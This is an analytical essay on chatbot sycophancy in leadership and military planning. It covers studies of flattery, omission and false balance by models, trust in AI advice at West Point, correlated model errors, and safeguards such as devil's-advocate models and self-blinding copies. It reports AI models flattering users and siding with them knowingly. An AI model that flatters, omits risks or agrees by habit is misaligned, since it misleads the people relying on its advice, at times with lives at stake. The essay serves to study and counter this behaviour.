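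A chatbot's manner also makes its flattery harder to notice. Television viewers could see Sergei Naryshkin squirm in front of Putin, while a chatbot's prose is equally smooth whether the plan is good or hopeless. Crude flattery is still easy to notice, as when ChatGPT told a user that a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius, but quieter flattery is harder to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. People who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support and for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do. The two groups gave similar ratings for practical advice and new perspectives, so nothing in the ratings suggests that users of the sycophantic chatbot felt short of information.

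The sources a chatbot cites offer some reassurance, but less than they seem to. Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe its answer came from there. The reader can still look the source up, and she argues that institutions should set aside resources for doing so. Checking sources will catch a regulation the chatbot invented, but it won't reveal a real one the chatbot left out.

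### Omission and balanced wording

Suppose the model replies to the commander, "There are reasonable arguments for waiting, and fuel deserves attention. On balance the plan looks ready for Friday, provided you monitor consumption." The reply contains no obvious falsehood and mentions both sides. But the force will run out of fuel halfway through a four-day operation, and the commander cannot prevent that by monitoring consumption.

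A reply can also slant a decision by giving every reason equal space. If it lists three reasons to go and three to wait, with a sentence for each, the commander may think the two sides are equally strong. Good morale could outweigh two of the reasons to wait, which might be the weather and a tired battalion, but no number of advantages can outweigh the third, the fuel problem.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several such habits among the forms of sycophancy. A reply may leave out a relevant concern, agree implicitly while hedging, match the user's certainty, or show "false balance toward absent parties". False balance could easily occur in a situation described in TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, where an executive tells a chatbot that a colleague is obstructive and asks how to handle it. The model hasn't seen the meetings or the executive's own behaviour. It might recommend patience and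 a frank talk, which sounds fair to the colleague, while accepting that the colleague is the problem. If the colleague was in fact objecting to a bad strategy, the company could discipline the person who was right.

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because people have to compare the reply with a better one they haven't seen, rather than with the facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues got round this by first establishing whether each user's claim deserved support, which is information a commander deciding about Friday doesn't have. An automatic grader then classified each reply, with omission as one of the categories. Its judgment of whether a reply had agreed inappropriately matched that of most human judges on 275 of 299 examples.

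The danger is greatest when lives depend on the omitted fact. In his Asser Institute study of military assistants, Jonathan Kwik imagines one that reports a target as clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. That report would be false, and a drone might reveal the error. A reply that "the last survey found no civilians" could be true and still do the same harm.

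### The West Point experiment

Trained officers may be better than other people at resisting a machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age, from nine countries, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

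In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer about half as often as the public (3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%). Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and skill at the task.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that they distrusted the machine far too much. That figure is doubtful because it is supposed to cover only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, which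 makes about 520 trials with advice, and the comparison covers 516.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they can't show it because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% for one still being tested). The extensively tested adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment, so its reputation gave them no reason to trust it more. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged trust, which it often would be outside a laboratory. But people could trust a chatbot too much in the same way because it has excellent scores on other tasks. Earlier research cited in the study found that people also make more errors of this kind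 with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a model could therefore make its remaining flattery harder to notice.

None of this advice was flattery, because the adviser's recommendations didn't depend on the participant's first answer and often contradicted it. The cadets' success was therefore in standing firm against bad objections, which a flatterer doesn't raise. If a cadet mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the adviser agrees, the cadet has no objection to resist, and confidence in their own judgement only makes the mistake worse.

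### Examining the adviser beforehand

A leader will struggle to detect flattery from a single reply, but an organisation that tests the model beforehand can learn far more about it than anyone could learn about a courtier. A commander can't find out what a deputy would have told a boss with the opposite leaning, because the deputy remembers the first conversation and knows who is asking. The organisation can give a model two prompts that ask the same question but state opposite leanings, without either reply affecting the other.

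One pair of prompts isn't enough to test for flattery, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model recommends going ahead 60% of the time when the user favours it and 50% of the time when the user doesn't. With 20 conversations of each kind, chance alone could shift the measured gap by about 30 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 of each, that margin shrinks to about four points. No ruler ever tested a vizier with even 20 such conversations, but a defence ministry could run all 2,000 before anyone used the model.

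In October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung published an answer from Gemini that supported his position in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, also consulted Gemini and received a warning that one justification for their attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. Han reports that she accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable reply, while his office said he had used Gemini only to verify legal facts. The conflicting answers don't prove her right, because the two politicians may have asked about different things. Anyone with both questions could test her accusation by running each a few hundred times, then removing the opinions from the wording and running them again.

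Records also help people notice machine flattery. Historians could read Saddam's files only after an invasion, but Burke warns in Small Wars Journal that chats on American government systems are not private and that members of the public can request some of them. An inspector could see what a general asked and what the model replied, but only if the general used the official system and the inspector had the authority to read the record. Bryson thinks there is no simple way to monitor whether a president uses AI well. She argues that the more powerful people are, the more they need people around them who can hold them to account.

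Advance testing can also miss the problem, as it did before OpenAI's April 2025 update. Parikh found that models may resist one way of prompting for agreement and give in to another. A leader's assistant may also behave differently from the model that testers examined, because it has a profile of the leader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that such profiles increased inappropriate agreement, so tests on a blank account would understate it. A commander who opens a new conversation and pretends to oppose Friday could also be misled if the assistant still has a profile of an officer who has planned the operation for months.

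### When three advisers agree

Leaders often protect themselves from a flatterer by asking several people. This helps only if the advisers make different mistakes.

Suppose half of all plans are sound, and each of three advisers judges a plan correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and all three wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. When they all approve a plan, the chance that it is unsound is therefore 0.8 / (51.2 + 0.8), or about 1.5%.

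Now suppose the advisers sometimes ask the same model and pass on its verdict, which is also right 80% of the time:

| How often all three pass on one verdict | All three right | All three wrong | Chance that a plan they all approve is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 51.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| A quarter of the time | 58.4% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Half the time | 65.6% | 10.4% | 13.7% |
| Always | 80% | 20% | 20% |

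In the last row, consulting three advisers is no more informative than consulting one. Even if they share a verdict only a quarter of the time, their unanimous approval is almost six times as likely to be wrong as that of independent advisers.

Flattery does more damage than ordinary shared errors, which reject good plans as often as they approve bad ones. Suppose each adviser tells the model that the commander favours Friday, and half the time this makes the model endorse the plan to all three, whatever the plan's merits. The rest of the time, the advisers judge independently. Overall, they will unanimously approve 75.6% of sound plans and 50.4% of unsound ones, so 40% of the plans they all approve will be unsound. The commander would do better to ask one honest adviser, whose approval would be wrong only 20% of the time.

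In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The test questions had known answers, so the 60% figure may not carry over to advice about a war or a merger.

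Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tried flattered users by favouring the user's existing leaning, though some did so much less than others. A second model is therefore worth consulting, but its advice is probably less independent than users might expect from a different company's product.

Human advisers can share an error without sharing a chatbot, as when many Western analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days. But GenAI.mil offers 3 million people the models of three companies, so a colonel, the staff officer who drafts the plan and the inspector who reviews it could easily consult the same model. Lee and Na found that sharing a model doesn't always produce agreement. Members of a loyal staff, however, are more likely than political opponents to mention the same leaning to it.

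### Less reason to ask the staff

A commander can still hear about the fuel from a person, but a flattering chatbot may make that conversation less appealing. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that making that person understand them would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough.

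Both effects were small. If one picked a person at random from each group, the sycophantic chatbot's user would expect to need more effort about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the researchers' three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This may be because they compared other people with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt that other people understood them better than it did, by 0.56 points, while the gap for users of the sycophantic chatbot was 0.13 points.

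In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the study did not find that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less.

Nobody has repeated this work with leaders and their staffs, but the effect might be stronger for them. Burke calls military leadership inherently lonely, and a senior officer told him that the people around you become less honest as you rise in rank. A general who rarely gets a straight answer from subordinates gives up less by turning to a chatbot. On the other hand, people can choose not to talk to their friends, while a commander can't run an operation without talking to staff such as the supply officer. But the commander decides how long the meeting lasts, and one who feels that they have discussed Friday enough may end it before anyone mentions the depot.

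## Which safeguards work for people and for machines

The commander could get better advice from both the staff and the model by not mentioning Friday until they have answered. Janis gave presidents much the same advice. One of his nine remedies for groupthink was for leaders to give a group its task without saying what they prefer or expect.

Janis's other remedies bring in criticism from other sources. Every member should act as a critical evaluator, and at least one should play devil's advocate. Outside experts should attend, members should discuss the group's ideas with trusted colleagues, and separate groups should work on the same question under different leaders. The main group should sometimes split up, and it should spend time on warning signals from rivals. After reaching a preliminary decision, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting to discuss remaining doubts. Janis admitted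 that all this could lead to long debates, hurt feelings, power struggles and leaks.

### Keeping the leader's view out of the question

Janis drew many of the remedies from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. By Janis's account, essentially the same group had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. This time Kennedy stayed away from some meetings. His brother Robert wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that even strong men often recommend what they think the president wants to hear. The advisers split up to write the cases for a naval blockade and for an air strike, then exchanged papers and criticised each other's. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union removed the missiles.

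The record doesn't fit the remedy neatly. Kennedy's tapes show that on the first day he told the group the United States would certainly take out the missiles, so his advisers knew his leaning before he began to stay away from meetings. On 27 October most of them opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he secretly offered the Soviets something close to that trade and told only a few advisers. So he reached part of the settlement by overruling the group, however well it had debated. One crisis that ended peacefully can't show which procedure helped. The experiments that Esser reviewed are better evidence that a leader who pushes an answer narrows the discussion.

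With a model, a user can withdraw an opinion even after typing it. Dubois and colleagues tried this with the debatable statements from their earlier tests. In one version, a separate model turned the user's statement into a question and passed only the question on. In another, the answering model did the rewriting itself before it replied. These are their estimates of sycophancy, on a statistical scale where lower is better and zero has no special meaning:

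| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.13 |
| An instruction to answer without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The answering model rewrites it as a question first | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites it and passes on the question | −0.55 |

The separate rewriter probably did best because the answering model never received the original statement. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

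Dubois and colleagues tested only single exchanges, with invented prompts on topics with no clear right answer. Rewriting a request also can't remove a preference that the assistant has stored in a profile of the commander, and it could remove relevant facts. If the commander favours Friday because an ally has promised extra fuel, the rewrite should drop the preference but keep the promise, so that the model can take it into account. Still, this safeguard may work better on a model than on a staff, who will remember what the commander said last week.

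### Advocates and a custodian

A leader's silence doesn't make advisers disagree. Even if its leader had kept quiet, the council would still have assumed that someone else had checked the fuel. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", a system in which officials who favour different options argue for them in front of the leader. A "custodian", who in Washington would usually be the national security adviser, keeps the debate fair. George thought the system needed enough time, a leader who takes part, and advocates with comparable information, influence and bargaining skill.

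He argued from the history of foreign policy, so his evidence consists of cases rather than experiments. Multiple advocacy addresses one clear failure before the Bay of Pigs, when Chester Bowles's strong objection got no further than Rusk. A good custodian would have included Bowles in the discussion, but a custodian who is also pushing a policy has a reason to exclude him.

A commander can ask a model to write the best case for Friday, for next week and for calling the operation off. It takes little effort to get an argument for each option this way, but it leaves out much of what George wanted. His advocates bring facts that only their own departments hold, while the model writes all three briefs from the same annex.

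A model may be more useful as the custodian. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three people choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. All three members saw some of the same ratings, and each also saw a few that the others didn't. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling their information.

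In two-thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat. The system scored how much a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate message would help at that moment, and sent the highest-scoring one if its score was high enough. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't steer anyone toward the right answer. All three members picked the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (32.6%) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (56.5%). Groups did equally well whether the model wrote to the whole group or to members privately.

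This is a large improvement, but it's unclear how much of it came from the devil's advocate messages, because the groups also got summaries and nudges. A group also counted as successful only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from helping people agree on an answer that one or two of them had already found. None of the groups had a boss, so the result may not apply to groups that do.

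### Dissent on request

Appointing a devil's advocate takes less organisation than multiple advocacy, because it only requires assigning one person to argue against the plan. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups using this method made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were happier with the process and keener to work together again.

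In work published in 2001, Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three. In a related study, the devil's advocate prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Listeners may not take dissent seriously when they know it is a role, much as Johnson's group could discount "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" before he spoke. They may also feel that they have now heard the other side.

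*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person asked to challenge powerful colleagues also risks becoming an outcast, and may not share the doubts that other people are hiding. Using a model at least spares a person the unpopularity. Lee and colleagues formed 24 groups of four and randomly made three members of each group senior and one junior. In one condition, a model posted a question challenging the majority after every eight turns of conversation. The atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied.

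In another condition, the junior member could also send the model a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Nobody else could tell whether a challenge came from the junior or the model. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that relaying dissent this way may obscure it or lead others to discount it. If the seniors dismissed an objection because they thought it was the model's, the junior who wrote it would find it hard to protest. The experiment focused on how members felt, so it doesn't show whether the groups made better decisions.

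An earlier experiment with an AI devil's advocate, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), found only a subtle effect on decisions. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." That could matter a good deal, because Solomon Asch found that people went along with a wrong majority far less often when even one other person broke from it. Another junior member thought that if the outcome would be the same, the group might as well decide without AI and save its energy.

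A model told to object is following an instruction, just as it is when it agrees. Its objections are useful only if it objects more often to bad plans than to good ones. Suppose half of all plans are unsound. If the model objects to 90% of the unsound plans and 90% of the sound ones, the commander learns nothing from an objection, because the chance that the plan is unsound stays at 50%. If it objects to 90% of the unsound plans but only 30% of the sound ones, an objection raises that chance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. A ministry can measure both rates by giving the model old plans, some with known flaws and some without.

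A critic that attacks everything can still be useful when its objections are easy to check. "Does the depot hold enough fuel?" is a good question no matter who asks it or why. Sincerity matters more when nobody can check the objection, because the listener then has to judge how seriously the critic takes the danger.

In Small Wars Journal, the army college teachers Woolley and McConnell propose a more ambitious safeguard, an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would list several explanations for the evidence and test each fact against all of them. They believe it would have made policymakers consider, before the 2003 Iraq War, that Saddam might be bluffing about his weapons. The method is sensible, but they report no test of the system, they chose the example knowing how it ended, and the policymakers could have switched the system off.

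### Rewarding good reasoning

Axelrod and Page advise leaders to judge advisers by the depth and coherence of their advice rather than reward or punish them for outcomes, according to the Ford School of Public Policy, though they concede that leaders can hardly help rewarding advice that turns out well. They also want a culture in which advisers are inclined to be honest.

Examining advisers' reasoning is clearly useful when a plan usually succeeds but has a 10% chance of disaster. Suppose one adviser says the plan will probably work, and another agrees but adds that there is a one-in-ten chance of losing the army. As Axelrod and Page point out, a single result would seldom distinguish between the two. A leader who examines their reasoning can tell them apart right away.

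But the leader is now judging the advisers' work, which is the source of the problem Prendergast described. A commander who wants to go on Friday is likely to find the case for Friday deep and coherent. The obvious fix is to have someone else judge the work, preferably someone who hasn't heard what the commander wants. This recommendation follows well from the model, but that is far from showing that real leaders can act on it.

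Woolley and McConnell suggest asking for numerical probabilities and tracking their accuracy. A common scoring rule penalises an adviser by the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting a disaster as 1 and its absence as 0. An adviser who believes the risk of disaster is 10% expects an average penalty of 0.09 for saying so and 0.10 for saying there is no risk. The difference is so small that the prospect of pleasing the commander could outweigh it.

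Developers face the same difficulty in preference training. They can ask raters to reward good reasoning, but the raters in Sharma and colleagues' work sometimes mistook persuasive writing for it. Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute suggests training military models on text that challenges mistaken assumptions, and penalising them for agreeing when the user is wrong. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported early success with extra training on artificial examples. After this training, Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions less often and stopped endorsing plainly false sums to match a user's view. The training worked best when the researchers left out claims that the model couldn't judge for itself. This seriously limits the method, because somebody must know the right answer before training begins, and nobody knows it for a decision that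 depends on future events.

### Telling the adviser not to flatter

Leaders who can't retrain an adviser can still ask for candour. When Saddam asked his ministers for it in 1982, one was candid and was punished, which taught the others not to be. That deterrent doesn't apply to a model, but asking one for candour is unreliable for other reasons.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates quarrelling over dishes, and gave models both sides in full. They changed only which account was labelled "my side" and which came first. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by an average of 9.34 on a log-odds scale. In a dispute the model would otherwise consider evenly balanced, a bias of that size means it sides with a person about 99% of the time when that person is the user and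 1% when the other party is. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, so the user would win the same dispute about 5% of the time.

Bhalla and Gligorić also found that a plain instruction of this kind could backfire, and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Their alternative gives the model ten worked examples and has it answer five questions in order:

1. What does the user's remark suggest?
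2. What would the answer be if the remark had suggested the opposite?
3. Which side does general knowledge favour?
4. What would the answer be without the remark?
5. What is the final answer?

On debate questions where the user expressed moderate confidence, Llama's SWAY score fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Before the change, Llama said yes about nine times as often when the user leaned toward yes as when the user leaned toward no, and afterwards only about 1.2 times as often. The most striking drop Bhalla and Gligorić report is from 1.40 to 0.02, for Claude Opus 4.6 with very confident users. But 1.40 matches its score for the most provocative wording, and its starting score across all the wordings they tried was about 0.45. Gemma 3 improved less and still scored 0.37 with very confident users.

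The reason the method works is less clear. The plain instruction limited the model to a one-word answer, while the five questions let it reason before answering, which might have helped by itself. Also, in all five worked examples where the user leans toward no, the first step wrongly describes the user as leaning toward yes. The method worked anyway, so correctly identifying the user's leaning may not be what makes it work.

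### The cost of a less agreeable model

Models that defer less to users may also defer less to sources that are right. Shapira and colleagues, who see sycophancy as part of how models take in new information, tested instructions that warned only against deferring to the user. The models also accepted fewer answers from experts, textbooks and tools, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 among the advanced models). In half of the questions, the model started with the wrong answer and the source offered the right one, so some of the answers the models rejected were correct.

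Bhalla and Gligorić found a more encouraging result when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidence for or against the claims in 100 of their questions. The model still took the evidence into account while using the five-question method. The two findings are compatible because Shapira and colleagues mostly supplied an answer attributed to a trustworthy source, without the reasons that Bhalla and Gligorić included. If that difference explains the results, a commander correcting a stubborn model should paste in the depot's inventory rather than write that the supply officer disagrees.

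A model may also start to disagree with users regardless of the merits. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to answer against very confident users before the five questions, and it still did afterward. It then said yes less than half as often to users who leaned toward yes as to those who leaned toward no. Bhalla and Gligorić warn that training models to score well on such tests may make them object or hedge out of habit. Such a model is as easy to steer as a flattering one, because a commander who wants Friday approved only has to pretend to oppose it.

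### Training the users

Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues in the journal *Global Policy* that user training is an important addition to developers' technical fixes, and that militaries could develop procedures for whatever sycophancy remains. The training would teach officers about the risk and how to avoid wording that triggers agreement.

The experiments on wording support Kwik's proposals up to a point, since officers are used to giving orders and might otherwise choose the commanding phrasing that Bhalla and Gligorić found most likely to sway a model. But a list of forbidden phrases would soon be out of date, because the newer models in Parikh's study resisted "right?" but gave way to "I've settled on". Teaching officers to leave out their preference would remain useful for longer. General warnings also help, though Chandra and colleagues' simulated user could still go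 wrong after receiving one. Kwik gives reasons for his proposals but doesn't report testing them with soldiers.

### Reviewing the worst case and keeping the prompts

Axelrod and Page also want formal procedures that make leaders consider worst-case scenarios. These procedures target their rational sycophant, who benefits when nobody discusses the unlikely disaster. If the adviser must answer "what happens if this fails?" in writing, he or she can't leave out the 10% without lying. Janis's second-chance meeting has a similar purpose, and Kennedy's advisers could have benefited from one after each change to the Bay of Pigs plan.

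Planners can also focus too much on the worst case. *Science and policy in extremis*, a study of the scientific advice that the British government received early in the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that planners shouldn't assume that the best policy for the worst case will also prevent disaster in milder ones. It recommends looking for policies with acceptable results across many scenarios, and telling leaders when they would seriously regret following the advice. The commander's staff might add ten armoured vehicles in case of an ambush, and fuelling them could empty the depot even if no ambush happens. A model can list many scenarios in seconds, but someone has to check whether the plan still works in the ordinary one.

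When the deputy brings the commander an AI assessment, the commander should also see the saved prompts the deputy used. "Assess this plan" and "write up why Friday works" may produce similar pages, and only the prompt shows which one is an assessment. Human advice rarely leaves such a complete record, and the secrecy before the Bay of Pigs discouraged keeping one. However, logs help only if someone reads them, and officers who expect an inspection may ask their frankest questions on a private phone instead.

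### An adviser who hasn't heard the leader's view

Janis proposed having outside groups work on the same question under different leaders. With people, this is slow and increases the risk of leaks. The groups also tend to hear what the president wants, whereas a fresh copy of a model receives only what someone sends it.

Christian and Mazor built a second adviser from a copy of the model that didn't know which side was the user's. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", then showed the original model the copy's ruling. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 79% of cases, and its bias toward the user fell well below the level any instruction alone had achieved. But it followed the copy more often when the ruling favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%), which Christian and Mazor call knowing sycophancy. The difference shows that the user's identity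 still influenced the model after it had received an impartial answer, which is troubling even if the model had no intention of favouring the user.

A leader should therefore read the uninformed copy's answer directly and not rely on the first model to pass it on. People also need to set up the copy themselves. The models could call one on their own, but in these disputes they seldom did, and when they did they often sent it too little information. Running the copy takes extra computing and time. The copy also shares the original's other errors, so it protects the commander from little besides the effect of having mentioned Friday. If the annex gives the wrong fuel figure, someone still has to check the fuel at the depot.

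| Safeguard | Evidence from people | Evidence from models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader withholds a view | Experiments on leaders who push an answer; the missile crisis fits only partly | Strong in short tests of debatable questions | Staff guess, and profiles remember |
| Multiple advocacy | Historical cases | Indirect: a model running the discussion helped groups pool facts | Needs time and advocates of similar strength |
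| Devil's advocate | Better than seeking consensus, worse than sincere dissent | Better atmosphere; effect on decisions unclear | May attack good and bad plans alike |
| Rewarding reasoning over results | Theory only | Extra training helped where the right answer was known | Whoever judges the reasoning may reward agreement |
| Asking for candour | Depends on what happened to the last candid adviser | Mixed; sometimes turns the model against the user | Unpredictable |
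| Considering the opposite view first | Not covered by the studies here | Large reductions for most models, on one-word answers | Can overcorrect |
| Training users | Little direct evidence | Wording clearly matters | Trigger phrases change with each model |
| Worst-case review | Theory, and lessons from COVID-19 | Little direct evidence | The worst case can crowd out likelier ones |
| Logged prompts | Written records help later inquiries | Prompts reveal the user's leaning | Someone has to read them |
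| Second adviser who hasn't heard the view | Janis's recommendation | Large reduction in bias toward the user | Shares the first model's other errors |
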